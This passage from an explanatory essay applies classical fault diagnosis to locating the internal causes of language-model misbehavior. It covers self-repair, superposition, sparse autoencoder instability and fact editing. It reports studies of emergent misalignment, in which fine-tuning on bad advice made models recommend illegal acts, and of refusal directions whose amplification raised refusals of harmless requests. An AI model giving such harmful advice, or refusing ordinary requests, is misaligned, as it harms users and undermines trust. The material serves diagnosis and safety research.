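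*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same thing in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts. Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. One earlier explanation was that models learn backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

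In *The Hydra Effect*, the compensation was usually incomplete, so ablation still gave some signal, but removing the more important layers could seem to matter least. Fine-tuning may make this worse. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the indirect-object task increased self-repair for one head, and suggests the training created more backups. If fine-tuning on bad advice had a similar effect, the resulting misbehavior would be harder to locate by ablation, but nobody appears to have tested this.

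Model size matters too. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied six Pythia models, which share the same training data and range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They calculated the damage from ablating the heads that retrieve the right name as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $H$ is the harm that reaches the output and $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads. $R$ is the gain from suppressor heads, which normally lower the score of the right name and now lower it less. $B$ is the change in all other components, and $N$ is a small effect of normalization.

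| For a removed contribution of 0.5 | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that reaches the output | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |
| Share left after suppressors weaken | 27% | nearly 90% |
| Suppression in the intact model, as a share of the margin | 25% | 5% |

Ablating the heads makes the smallest model slightly better at the task, so an investigator would conclude that they did nothing or even did harm. In the largest model, the same test would show about three quarters of their true contribution. This is encouraging for anyone diagnosing large models, but the result covers only one simple task, and current models are much larger than 12 billion parameters.

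### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is the release of an opposition already at work in the intact model, rather than the activation of a part that had been waiting for a failure, which is what the word "backup" suggests.

Ahmad and colleagues asked Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers then gradually changed these neurons' values. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ the neurons had their normal values, at $\lambda = 0$ they had values halfway between those for the two statements, and at $\lambda = -1$ they had the values from the opposite statement. At each dose, the researchers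 measured how much a later part $r$ of the model contributed to the verdict.

If $r$ were a backup that switches on, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. What they found was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the signal is neutral, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly $r$ responds to the signal. A part with a negative $\gamma_r$ contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses in between.

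The evidence is good but narrow. It comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose parts whose weights already promoted or suppressed words about truth. The proportion of counterweights could be quite different elsewhere. They also tested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

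The measurements by Gong and colleagues seem compatible with this, although the researchers call the backups dormant. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew step by step as the researchers removed more of the name movers.

Layers also commonly oppose each other in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a similarity that far from zero. The pattern appeared during pre-training and was absent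 from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

For diagnosis, this looks a lot like M2 and A2 (an inference that Patrawala and colleagues don't draw). One part of a model could push toward a harmful answer in every run while a second part cancels it. If fine-tuning weakened the second part, the harmful answer would appear, and a comparison with the original model would point to the second part. Ablating the first part would stop the answer just as well. An investigator can defend calling either part "the cause", but the first part would also be present in the original model.

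### Looking for hidden backups

If the compensating parts respond in proportion, an investigator can find them by slightly reducing the suspected part's signal, rather than removing it, and seeing which contributions rise. But a compensating part could also be perfectly dormant. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, such a part can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one by its activation, its gradient or the effect of ablating it alone.

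The method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known heads, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows from the first ablation to the second. This resembles a step in Reiter's tree search that sets one suspect aside and checks whether the remaining components still contain a conflict.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking put the eight known backups in the indirect-object circuit ahead of the other heads, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their method scored 0.941, an improved version of attribution patching scored 0.665, and ablating each head alone scored 0.603. When they first removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, their method's score fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular name movers, not to damage in general.

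The results elsewhere are weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, the ranking agreed with a direct measurement of self-repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the investigator to have already found the main heads. If two heads were perfectly redundant, ablating heads one at a time would never identify the first one to remove.

### Estimating interactions

The general quantity behind all of this is the interaction between two components. If $e(S)$ is the effect of removing the set $S$, then

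$$I(A, B) = e(\{A, B\}) - e(\{A\}) - e(\{B\})$$

For the two heads in the earlier table, the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ if either head is enough to produce the answer and $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ if the answer requires both. It is zero if their effects add. A positive interaction therefore indicates redundancy. Measuring every interaction is difficult because a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and triples can interact as well.

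SPEX and ProxySPEX deal with this by assuming that only a few components or interactions matter, much as the Lasso method assumes that only a few heads do. Bair and colleagues describe ProxySPEX as reconstructing a model's output more accurately than a method without interactions. It is also expensive. The original experiments used 5,000 evaluations for each group of three layers. Bair and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with a smaller budget and compared it with their own method:

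| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | Change in math accuracy after removing the top five (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96, in three layers | 500 | −41.9 |
| Lasso without interactions | all 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 |

They conclude that modeling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose, and this seems right for arithmetic. But the comparison can't show how either method would handle a redundant cause, because both searched for heads that damage arithmetic, and a few heads in this model do so even with their backups in place. ProxySPEX also had only a tenth of its original budget.

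No statistical method can estimate an interaction between heads that the experiment never removes together. If each mask removes 2% of heads, a particular pair is removed together in one of every 2,500 masks on average, compared with one of every 100 if each mask removes 10%.

Some misbehavior involves far more than five heads. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied a mistake in which Llama-3.1-8B copies an irrelevant fact from earlier in the prompt. For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the model becomes more likely to give "Tokyo" as the capital of China. They removed the highest-ranked heads and measured how much of the right answer's lost advantage returned.

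| Heads removed | Share of the lost advantage restored |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.72 |
| 80 | 1.46 |

(A value above 1 means that the right answer ended up with a larger advantage than it had without the irrelevant fact.)

The first 20 heads restored 0.21 and the next 20 restored 0.52. If the heads' effects were additive and the ranking were correct, the first 20 should have restored more. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because other heads can still do the copying after the first few are removed. An imperfect ranking could also produce it, and the table isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Either way, an investigator who stopped after 20 heads might have dismissed a group that contains most of the cause.

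### Faults that come and go

The General Diagnostic Engine assumes that a component doesn't spontaneously change its behavior. In *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults* (2009), Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu drop this assumption for machines that process objects, such as a printing press with many paper paths. They also allow interaction faults, in which two parts each work alone but fail together. In one example, a machine in a candy factory leaves a tiny rip in the wrapper, and the next machine has a small protrusion that sometimes catches on it. Repairing either machine is enough, as with the two heads in the AND case.

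An example with three components illustrates the reasoning. A job that uses A and B fails, a job that uses B and C succeeds, and a job that uses only A succeeds. If faults are permanent and components fail separately, the two successes show that all three components work, so neither a single fault nor several at once can explain the failure. Either some component fails only occasionally, or A and B fail only when used together.

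Kuhn and colleagues have the program start with the simplest assumptions and relax them only when they lead to a contradiction like this one. Allowing everything from the start would be impractical because, with interaction faults, three components have 128 possible diagnoses instead of 8.

If a fault comes and goes, a successful run no longer clears the parts it used. Language models have this problem too, since the same prompt can give a harmful answer once and good answers many times. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior with a 1% rate at least once, an investigator needs $n$ independent answers, where

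$$1 - 0.99^n \geq 0.95, \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

This means 299 answers, or about 300. For a behavior with a 0.1% rate, it takes about 3,000.

The calculation assumes that every answer has the same 1% chance of being harmful. If the model always misbehaves on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, 300 answers to a single prompt will probably show nothing. The fault then depends on the input, like an inverter stuck at 1, and isn't really intermittent, so the investigator needs to test more prompts.

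Testing a repair takes even more answers. If 300 answers in a row are good after an ablation, the rate of bad answers is probably below 1%, but the ablation may have removed only part of the cause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs about 4,700 answers from each version of the model. Redundant causes multiply the number of answers needed, because the investigator may have to test suspects in combination. Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten suspects, with 300 answers for each, takes about 307,000 answers per prompt.

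Once a harmful answer has appeared, the investigator can avoid most of this sampling by measuring how an ablation changes the probability of that exact text. But this tests only the harmful answers already found, and an ablation that makes one unlikely may leave others as probable as before.

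## Which assumptions fail when representations are distributed?

The last section's examples treated attention heads A and B as separate parts, each with one job. But in much of a network, a single neuron can contribute to several unrelated behaviors, each of which can involve thousands of other neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, is the usual explanation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

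$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how active that feature is. Nearly all the $a_j$ are zero at any moment, and the number of features $m$ is much larger than the number of neurons.

For a small example, suppose two neurons have to store three features, for tax, cooking and harmful advice. The best arrangement spaces the directions 120 degrees apart:

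$$f_{\text{tax}} = (1, 0), \qquad f_{\text{cook}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_{\text{harm}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. If only tax is active, the tax reading is 1 and the other two are $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes this interference. If tax and cooking are both active, each reading is only $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the arrangement works well only if features are rarely active together.

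The table shows how strongly the network reads each feature, when it alone is active, after an investigator sets one neuron to zero.

| Active feature | Both neurons intact | Neuron 1 at zero | Neuron 2 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooking | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Harmful advice | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Zeroing neuron 2 removes three quarters of the signal for harmful advice, so someone looking for the source of that advice would suspect it. Zeroing it also removes three quarters of the signal for cooking. A cooking prompt then also gives a reading of 0.25 for harmful advice, so the network no longer distinguishes the two. Reiter's predicate $\text{AB}(c)$ requires each component to be either faulty or sound, and neither label fits neuron 2, because most of the harmful signal passes through it and cooking depends on it.

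### What happens to conflicts, candidates and probabilities

Reiter's method takes a list of components as given. For a circuit, the list comes from the wiring diagram. For neural networks, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the options, which include whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions that span multiple neurons. An investigator could in principle list all $2^n$ groups that can be formed from $n$ neurons, but could not list all directions, because there are infinitely many.

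The choice of component list affects the diagnosis. In the example, harmful advice is a single fault when the components are directions but a double fault when they are neurons, because altering either neuron alone leaves at least a quarter of the signal. If every component has a 1% chance of being broken, the classical formula makes the double fault 99 times less probable than the single fault, although the network is unchanged. Whether a candidate is minimal also depends on the list.

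The classical method also assumes that each part has one function. Neurons often have several, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that attention heads do too. Bair and colleagues found that zeroing head 3 in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the average math score by about 41 points and the average coding score by about 44, but raised the average score for swearing and rhyming by 21. Whether this head is faulty therefore depends on what the investigator wants the model to do.

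A part that serves every behavior belongs to the conflict for every symptom, so conflicts that contain such parts remain correct but do little to narrow the search. Exoneration becomes risky, because a good answer about cooking would clear neuron 2 even if another of its functions were faulty. Following de Kleer and Williams's program Sherlock, one could give each neuron a separate fault mode for every combination of functions that might fail. A neuron with ten functions would then have 1,024 modes, compared with four per gate in their tests.

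Some parts of a model seem to have a specific function but don't. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B as it answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Zeroing these neurons cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing, because the values barely differed between questions. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the answer needs, as a chip needs its supply voltage, rather than knowledge of capitals. An investigator who tested only by zeroing would suspect them in every wrong answer about capitals.

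Independence fails for a more basic reason. Each training step computes one overall error and adjusts nearly all the weights to reduce it, so whatever changes one part usually changes others too. The ten features that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-4o all rose after fine-tuning on bad advice. If each had an independent 1% chance of rising, the chance of all ten rising together would be $10^{-20}$, and de Kleer and Williams's program would rank almost any other explanation higher. Which features rise together also depends on the data. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate two sarcasm features, and subtly wrong advice tended to activate an understatement feature.

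The error also affects the choice of measurements, because the minimum-entropy rule uses the same probabilities. An engineer who suspects a power surge can add the power supply to the list of components, as one part whose failure breaks several others. For a model, the equivalent part would be the fine-tuning run. Adding it corrects the probabilities but does not show where in the network to look.

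The remaining assumption is that few parts are at fault. Suppose 12 neurons contribute equally to a behavior, and stopping it requires removing half of their total effect. Removing any six is enough, so there are 924 minimal candidates. With 100 such neurons there would be about $10^{29}$. In the capital experiment, where the neurons did not contribute equally, Yavuz counted between 15 and 306 minimal sets per question that produced at least half of the full group's effect. A hitting-set algorithm could list these sets, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one of them.

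### Directions as the list of parts

Many researchers have responded by replacing the neurons on the list with directions. In the two-neuron example, an investigator can remove the harmful direction from any activation by subtracting $(x \cdot f_{\text{harm}})\, f_{\text{harm}}$. The reading for harmful advice falls to zero, and tax and cooking each keep a reading of 0.75. This repair is much better than zeroing either neuron, but it still does some damage because three directions in two dimensions can't all be at right angles. A perfect sparse autoencoder would avoid that damage, since it would give the harmful feature an activation of zero on a cooking prompt and there would be nothing to subtract.

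In the best-known success, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction controlled whether chat models refused requests, which looked like a single-fault diagnosis. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) complicated that diagnosis by finding cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including dangerous requests, incomplete questions and harmless requests that only sound dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and refusals of harmless requests rose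 alongside refusals of harmful ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

An investigator can therefore tell the 11 directions apart by reading the refusals, but not from the refusal rate alone. Some of the similarity may be geometric, because when two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding two units of one also adds one unit of the other. Joad and colleagues offer a fuller explanation, in which the different kinds of refusal share a core of features and add specialized ones for style and subject. Suppressing the directions separated them better than amplifying them did. With the safety-related direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests.

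### One misalignment direction or several?

Emergent misalignment is a multiple fault even on the most favorable list of parts, though the toxic persona feature's strong effect made the diagnosis look like a similar success. The ten features that Wang and colleagues ended up with have different effects. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. When they scored the fine-tuned models on several kinds of misbehavior, no model's profile matched that of any single feature.

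Pre-training text can at least offer clues about where a feature came from. Vetter and colleagues compared their causal features with a million web documents from a pre-training collection, and the closest matches repeatedly included stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. A similar search for neuron 2 would be of little use.

Researchers disagree about whether the same direction is responsible in different models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) challenges a 2025 finding by Soligo and colleagues that models misaligned by different datasets converge on nearly the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted a direction from each of several fine-tuned versions of the same original model and compared the directions.

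| Original model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

The last row is the most surprising because it has the same content in a different format. So the convergence seems real among datasets written as ordinary conversation, but weak or absent in other datasets.

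The disagreement matters for repair. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A technician who finds a bad chip in one radio will check the same chip in the next radio with the same symptom. Here, applying one model's diagnosis to the other failed, even though both began as identical copies. This is a single pair of models with low rates, but it is a clear warning against assuming that a diagnosis transfers.

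Li and colleagues prefer to explain the misbehavior by how close prompts are to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, a fine-tuned model gave worse answers to prompts that the original model represented as closer to that data (an average rank correlation of −0.73). They argue that this rules out a general switch to an evil persona, because models merely instructed to be evil showed almost no such correlation on average. But for Olmo, the correlation was about the same with the evil instruction (−0.66) as with fine-tuning (−0.65). A persona feature that fine-tuning activates more strongly near the training data would also fit the result, so the evidence against an all-or-nothing switch is stronger than the evidence against persona features.

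### What sparse autoencoder features cost

An investigator who gets the directions from a sparse autoencoder gets only approximations. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each design the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

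Almost all the recovered features were common. This is a problem for diagnosis because the cause of a rare misbehavior may well be a rare feature. Real features probably don't point in random directions as these did, so the percentages may not apply to them. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the list includes the right parts.

They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' components at, or close to, their random starting values. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 for making targeted edits, compared with 0.72. A readable label and a successful edit are therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses a feature. The standard tests would hardly reveal it if normal features were meaningless, though the experiment doesn't show that they are.

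The parts also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a punctuation feature in a small dictionary can split into separate features for question marks, periods and commas in a larger one. In absorption, the general feature remains but does not activate in cases that a specialized feature covers. For example, a feature for criminal advice might not activate on advice about robbing banks because a bank robbery feature covers it. Ablating the general feature would then leave that advice unchanged, and the investigator would wrongly rule out the feature.

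*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that splitting eventually stops at some smallest unit. The paper trains a second autoencoder on the directions of the first and finds that features from large dictionaries can be combinations of simpler ones, which resemble the features of smaller dictionaries. A single fault in one dictionary can therefore be a triple fault in another, and neither count is the true one.

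Retraining with the same data and a different random seed also changes the list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Smaller dictionaries are more consistent between runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features had a match in a second run with a dictionary of 512, compared with 54.5% for a dictionary of 32,768, though the larger dictionary also allowed twice as many active features.

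More training data helps, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of the features closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder. With 50 million, 29% did.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. A suspected feature with a strong causal effect is therefore more likely to reappear than the 30% figure implies, and an investigator can check by training a second autoencoder. Even the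 unstable features lie in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear, though each run divides them differently. These subspaces resemble what circuit engineers call an ambiguity group, a set of faults that the available measurements can't tell apart.

### Many explanations of the same network

Even when the list of parts is agreed, several incompatible accounts of what they do can fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

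They first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and keeping whatever still computed XOR perfectly, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' actual values. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, with perfect matches for both algorithms.

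As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Training a small network on several tasks together reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform far more than four tasks, but nobody can count all the explanations in a network of that size.

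Méloux and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability, a term from statistics. For a diagnostician, it is a failure of diagnosability, because the available measurements can't settle which part is at fault. Take two standard ways to build XOR from gates:

$$(A \text{ OR } B) \text{ AND } (A \text{ NAND } B) \qquad\qquad (\neg A \text{ AND } B) \text{ OR } (A \text{ AND } \neg B)$$

Suppose damage makes the network output 1 when both inputs are 1. On the left-hand account, the minimal candidates are the NAND gate and the final AND gate. On the right-hand account, they are the two inner AND gates and the final OR gate. An engineer would normally measure a wire to narrow such a list. But Méloux and colleagues had already measured every neuron of the undamaged network, and many accounts fit all the measurements. An engineer in the classical case lacks measurements but has one system description,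 which these complete measurements did not provide.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much, since many of the explanations were equally simple. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

Yavuz tested whether trained language models have the same problem, using two-step questions such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone into a run on the full question. There were 32 cases, covering three small models and many different chains of facts. In 28 of them, the model then preferred the answer to the first step (such as "Simba") over the right answer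 ("Scar"). Yavuz also tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in every case. The smallest subsets that produced this effect had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each produced it alone.

Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. In the circuit of multipliers and adders, {A1} and {M1} were rival candidates, and measuring $X$ decided between them. But if two separate groups of neurons can each change the answer, they aren't rivals, and no correct measurement would eliminate either one.

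Circuits that look different may still lead to the same diagnosis. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines 75 circuits extracted from five Pythia models for copying tokens of different frequencies from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, as if the model had specialized. But connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Most of the apparent differences came from the circuit search, which has to choose among interchangeable connections. The same tests can detect real differences, since they found one in small transformers that had learned two different rules.

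*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Both findings can be right because they concern different circuits. An investigator who gets two circuits from two searches should therefore run each one on the other's prompts before deciding whether they disagree. These tests should keep only the selected connections, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components inflated a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

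Separately trained networks can have real differences in mechanism even when they behave the same. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studies 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. All were trained to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and all were always right. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A sound network is therefore a poor system description for a faulty one of the same design, even if the two once behaved identically.

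### An intervention that opens an unused path

Working with directions also introduces an error that can't occur with whole neurons. Suppose neuron 1 has the value 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but no later layer reads it. Neuron 2 would raise the harmful score if it were active, but it is 0 on every prompt. The harmful answers come from somewhere else, and patching either neuron alone from a harmful run into a harmless run changes nothing.

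Now let the investigator patch along the direction halfway between them, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, and their difference along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$. The patched activation is

$$(0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\, v = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Neuron 2 is now at $\tfrac{1}{2}$, a value it never takes in normal use, and the harmful score rises. The patch has used the information in neuron 1 to change neuron 2, so $v$ appears to carry the harmful signal. Ablating $v$ in the harmful run is equally misleading, because it pushes neuron 2 to $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and lowers the score.

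Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 under the name "interpretability illusion". Méloux and colleagues summarize the illusion as the activation of dormant pathways, which leads to a false account of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues, whose search method was open to the objection, replied in 2024. They argued, among other things, that the explanations their method finds still let people predict and manipulate the network, which was their goal. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute settled once each side states its goal.

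Pushing on $v$ works, so $v$ may be perfectly good for stopping harmful answers. But it is the wrong diagnosis for the answer about robbing a bank, whose real cause is still in place. The way to check is to split $v$ into the part that changes the output of later weights and the part that doesn't, then patch each separately. In the example, neither part has any effect alone, which shows that $v$ only appeared to be the cause. The split is harder to make in a deep network, because it has to account for every later layer.

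### How fine should the parts be?

Still, there is good evidence that networks localize particular skills and facts. A handful of attention heads accounts for much of a model's arithmetic, and Bair and colleagues found that disabling heads they had identified with one math test cut accuracy on a different test by 60 points. That is hard to explain if the skill is spread evenly through the network. These heads are necessary but not sufficient, since models that kept them but lost most of the others performed poorly. Yavuz's groups of 12 neurons also kept their effect when the question was reworded, though they had much less effect on other questions. Nobody has shown that a disposition such as giving harmful advice depends on only a few heads.

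Classical practice suggests that a diagnosis needs to be only as specific as the repair. A technician who is going to replace a whole circuit board doesn't need to know which chip on it has failed. Siddiqi and Huang's program needed fewer measurements because it treated a group of gates as one component. If several autoencoder features always fall in the same subspace, the investigator can list the subspace as one component without determining which feature is responsible. The same applies to circuits within a model, for which Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

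Grouping also reduces the problem with probabilities, because features that rise together during fine-tuning become one component with a single probability of being at fault. The problem remains between groups, since the same training run shaped them all.

Removing a bigger group is more likely to damage something the model needs. Nadaf found that removing the persona directions during fine-tuning also kept the model from learning the narrow task. A sensible unit is probably the smallest one that reappears with a new seed and new prompts. That can be a single attention head for arithmetic, but for emergent misalignment the current evidence points to a subspace of several directions that an investigator has to find again for each fine-tuned model.

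## How can a diagnosis be checked?

An engineer who suspects adder A1 can swap in a new adder and read $F$ again. If $F$ rises from 10 to 12, A1 was broken. This is a good test because the new adder only adds its two inputs, so it can't correct another component's error. If M1 were broken instead, the new adder would still output 10.

There are no spare attention heads, but an investigator has three substitutes for this test:

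- Alter the suspected component and see whether the misbehavior stops and the model's other abilities survive.
- Use the diagnosis to predict the result of a new experiment.
- Plant a known fault in a model and see whether the method of diagnosis finds it.

### Repairing the suspect

Repair seems a natural check on a diagnosis, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the best place to change a fact had little to do with where the model appeared to store it. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and located each by causal tracing, the method of the Space Needle experiment described earlier. The tracing effect of a layer is

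$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the right answer in one of the three runs. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised run, so a layer that brings it back to 0.462 has an effect of 0.5.

They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME changes a single matrix in one feed-forward block, and they tried it at nine layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

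These two percentages make the result look stronger than it is. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The broader comparison, across four editing methods and five tasks that included erasing and strengthening a fact, is more convincing. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

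Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up at other layers. An engineer could do the same in the circuit by wiring in an extra part that adds 2 to $F$. The output would then read 12 whichever component was broken, so this "repair" would not show whether A1 was at fault. An edit to a network can work like the extra part, since the editing method can use any change that produces the desired answer. Copying a component back from the pre-fine-tuning model would be closer to a real replacement, although fine-tuning has also changed the components around it.

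A successful repair shows that changing a component is enough to stop the behavior, but not that the component was causing it. Many earlier studies confirmed a location by editing it, without checking whether the same edit would work as well elsewhere.

### Does a better location give a better repair?

The main reply is that causal tracing targets the wrong components. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that choosing which components to edit by their effect on the output often works no better than updating the whole model. They argue that such methods tend to find the components that turn a fact into an answer, so editing them leaves the fact available to other components.

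The researchers looked instead for the layers that retrieve the fact. They trained small classifiers to predict athletes' sports from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then edited only the feed-forward blocks in those layers to give the athletes a different sport. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, these edits held up better when the question became multiple choice, and also when the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested whether the other half came back. But this approach requires a fairly detailed account of how the model recalls facts, and nobody has a comparable account of how a model comes to recommend robbing a bank.

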